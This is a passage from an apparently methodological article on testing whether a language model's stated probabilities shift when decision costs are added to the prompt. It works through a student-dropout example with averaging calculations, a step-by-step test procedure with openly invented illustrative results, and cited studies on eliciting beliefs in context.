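Smolin and Wilder also repeated the outcome test and found that, for highly capable models, the outcome added little beyond the inferred belief. This version is easier to pass than the medical one because it uses many replies, which reduces noise, and infers the belief partly from the decision it then tests.

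### How averaging can make a decision worse

Return to the student for whom unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so that the decision threshold is 0.091. Suppose the reference belief is 0.15, so that the college should offer support, and the repetition spread is 0.10. If the replies follow a bell curve, the chance that an average of r replies falls below the threshold is

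Φ[(0.091 − average) / (0.10/√r)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Now suppose that adding the costs to the prompt lowers the average stated probability to 0.07 and leaves the spread unchanged.

| Replies averaged | Chance of withholding support, evidence-only prompt | Chance of withholding support, prompt with payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 58% |
| 5 | 9% | 68% |
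| 25 | 0.2% | 85% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 98% |

Averaging replies removes nearly all of the mistakes that come from noise with the evidence-only prompt, but with the payoff prompt it makes the changed decision more certain. The bell curve is a rough approximation for single replies, because it puts some of them below zero, but it becomes more accurate as more replies are averaged.

If the student's true chance of dropping out is 0.15, the expected cost is 85 with support and 150 without it. Using 25 replies instead of one with the payoff prompt therefore raises the expected loss from wrong decisions from about 38 to 55. If the true chance is 0.07, the payoff prompt gives the better answer, because the expected cost is 93 with support and 70 without it. We would need outcomes from many similar students to know which prompt to trust.

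Averaging over different prompts can cancel shifts that go in different directions, but it doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Suppose 30% of students drop out. One prompt leads the model to use a clue that splits the students into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40, and another prompt does the same with an unrelated clue. Each prompt's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the clues are independent among dropouts and among those who stay, students who get 0.20 from both prompts have a true chance of about 0.13, and those who get 0.40 from both have a chance of about 0.51. Their averages, 0.20 and 0.40, are too close to the overall rate of 0.30. Averaging would help a model whose forecasts are too extreme, because it would pull them towards the middle. To measure the effect in a particular model, a researcher could use the same number of calls on one wording and on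 many, then score both averages against outcomes.

### A test procedure

The designs above can be combined into a test that a college or hospital could run on its own cases:

1. Collect about 200 past cases with known outcomes, including many whose estimates are likely to fall near the decision threshold.
2. Ask for the probability with the evidence alone, ten times per case, each in a new session. Divide the replies into two batches of five and use one batch for the reference belief.
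3. Add the payoffs and ask five more times. Keep the question about the event and the answer format exactly the same, and state that the costs carry no information about the case.
4. Swap the costs of the two errors and ask five times.
5. Replace the costs with irrelevant text of the same length and ask five times. Several different texts are better than one.
6. If the model will make decisions itself, ask for those in separate sessions.

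Without the last step, this takes 25 replies per case, or 5,000 in total. For each prompt, the researcher reports the repetition spread and the average signed change from the reference belief. With r replies per prompt and spreads s_A and s_B, the noise-corrected shift is

√(RMSE² − s_A²/r − s_B²/r),

or zero if the amount under the root is negative. The last measure is the share of cases in which the average moves across the decision threshold. Here is an invented set of results, with a spread of 0.10 for every prompt:

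| Measure | Evidence alone, second batch | Irrelevant text | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed change | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| RMSE | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Noise-corrected shift | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Decisions changed | 7% | 9% | 18% |

After correction for noise, adding the payoffs moved a typical estimate by 0.10, but the signed change was only +0.02 because some students' estimates rose and others fell. If the payoffs act independently of the added length, they account for about 0.09 of the 0.10. Adding the payoffs also changed the decision more often than adding irrelevant text did, by 9 percentage points.

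The second batch is needed to interpret the last row because, for the student with a reference belief of 0.15, two averages of five replies to the *same* prompt lead to different decisions 17% of the time.

The researcher should then score each prompt's average estimates against the outcomes, using the Brier score and the actual losses from the decisions. A prompt that shifts the estimates may also make them more accurate.

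### The case for asking in context

A serious objection to the procedure is that it treats the evidence-only answer as the reference. A model that makes decisions after a long conversation, and after reading about costs and company rules, may hold a different belief then from the one it states in a clean session. Someone who wants to predict or explain its decisions needs to know the belief it holds when it decides.

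Smolin and Wilder provide direct evidence for this view. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about each case five times, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The probabilities also predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same piece of reasoning. A belief that a researcher measures in a new session therefore partly reflects different reasoning from that behind the decision.

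But asking a model for its confidence in the same conversation can change what it does next, as it can with people. Pal and colleagues told three open models to add a confidence percentage to their answers, and then disputed the answers. Asking for the percentage raised the agreement between confidence and willingness to stand by an answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.19 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

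Researchers can copy the conversation after the model has reasoned, then ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Both answers then share the same reasoning, and neither can influence the other. The same method can test whether payoffs change the stated probability, by adding them to one copy before asking for a probability in both. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, this test needs only half as many replies as separate sessions would for the same precision. It would miss any effect of the payoffs on the reasoning, so a full test also needs sessions in which the model reads the payoffs before it reasons.

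The objection doesn't make the shifted number a better estimate of the event. A college that wants to know how many students will leave can give the model only the evidence, check its answers against past outcomes, and apply the costs itself. If the college lets the model decide, it also needs the model's estimate when the prompt includes the costs. A difference between the two estimates shows that the model is acting on one that changes with the costs.
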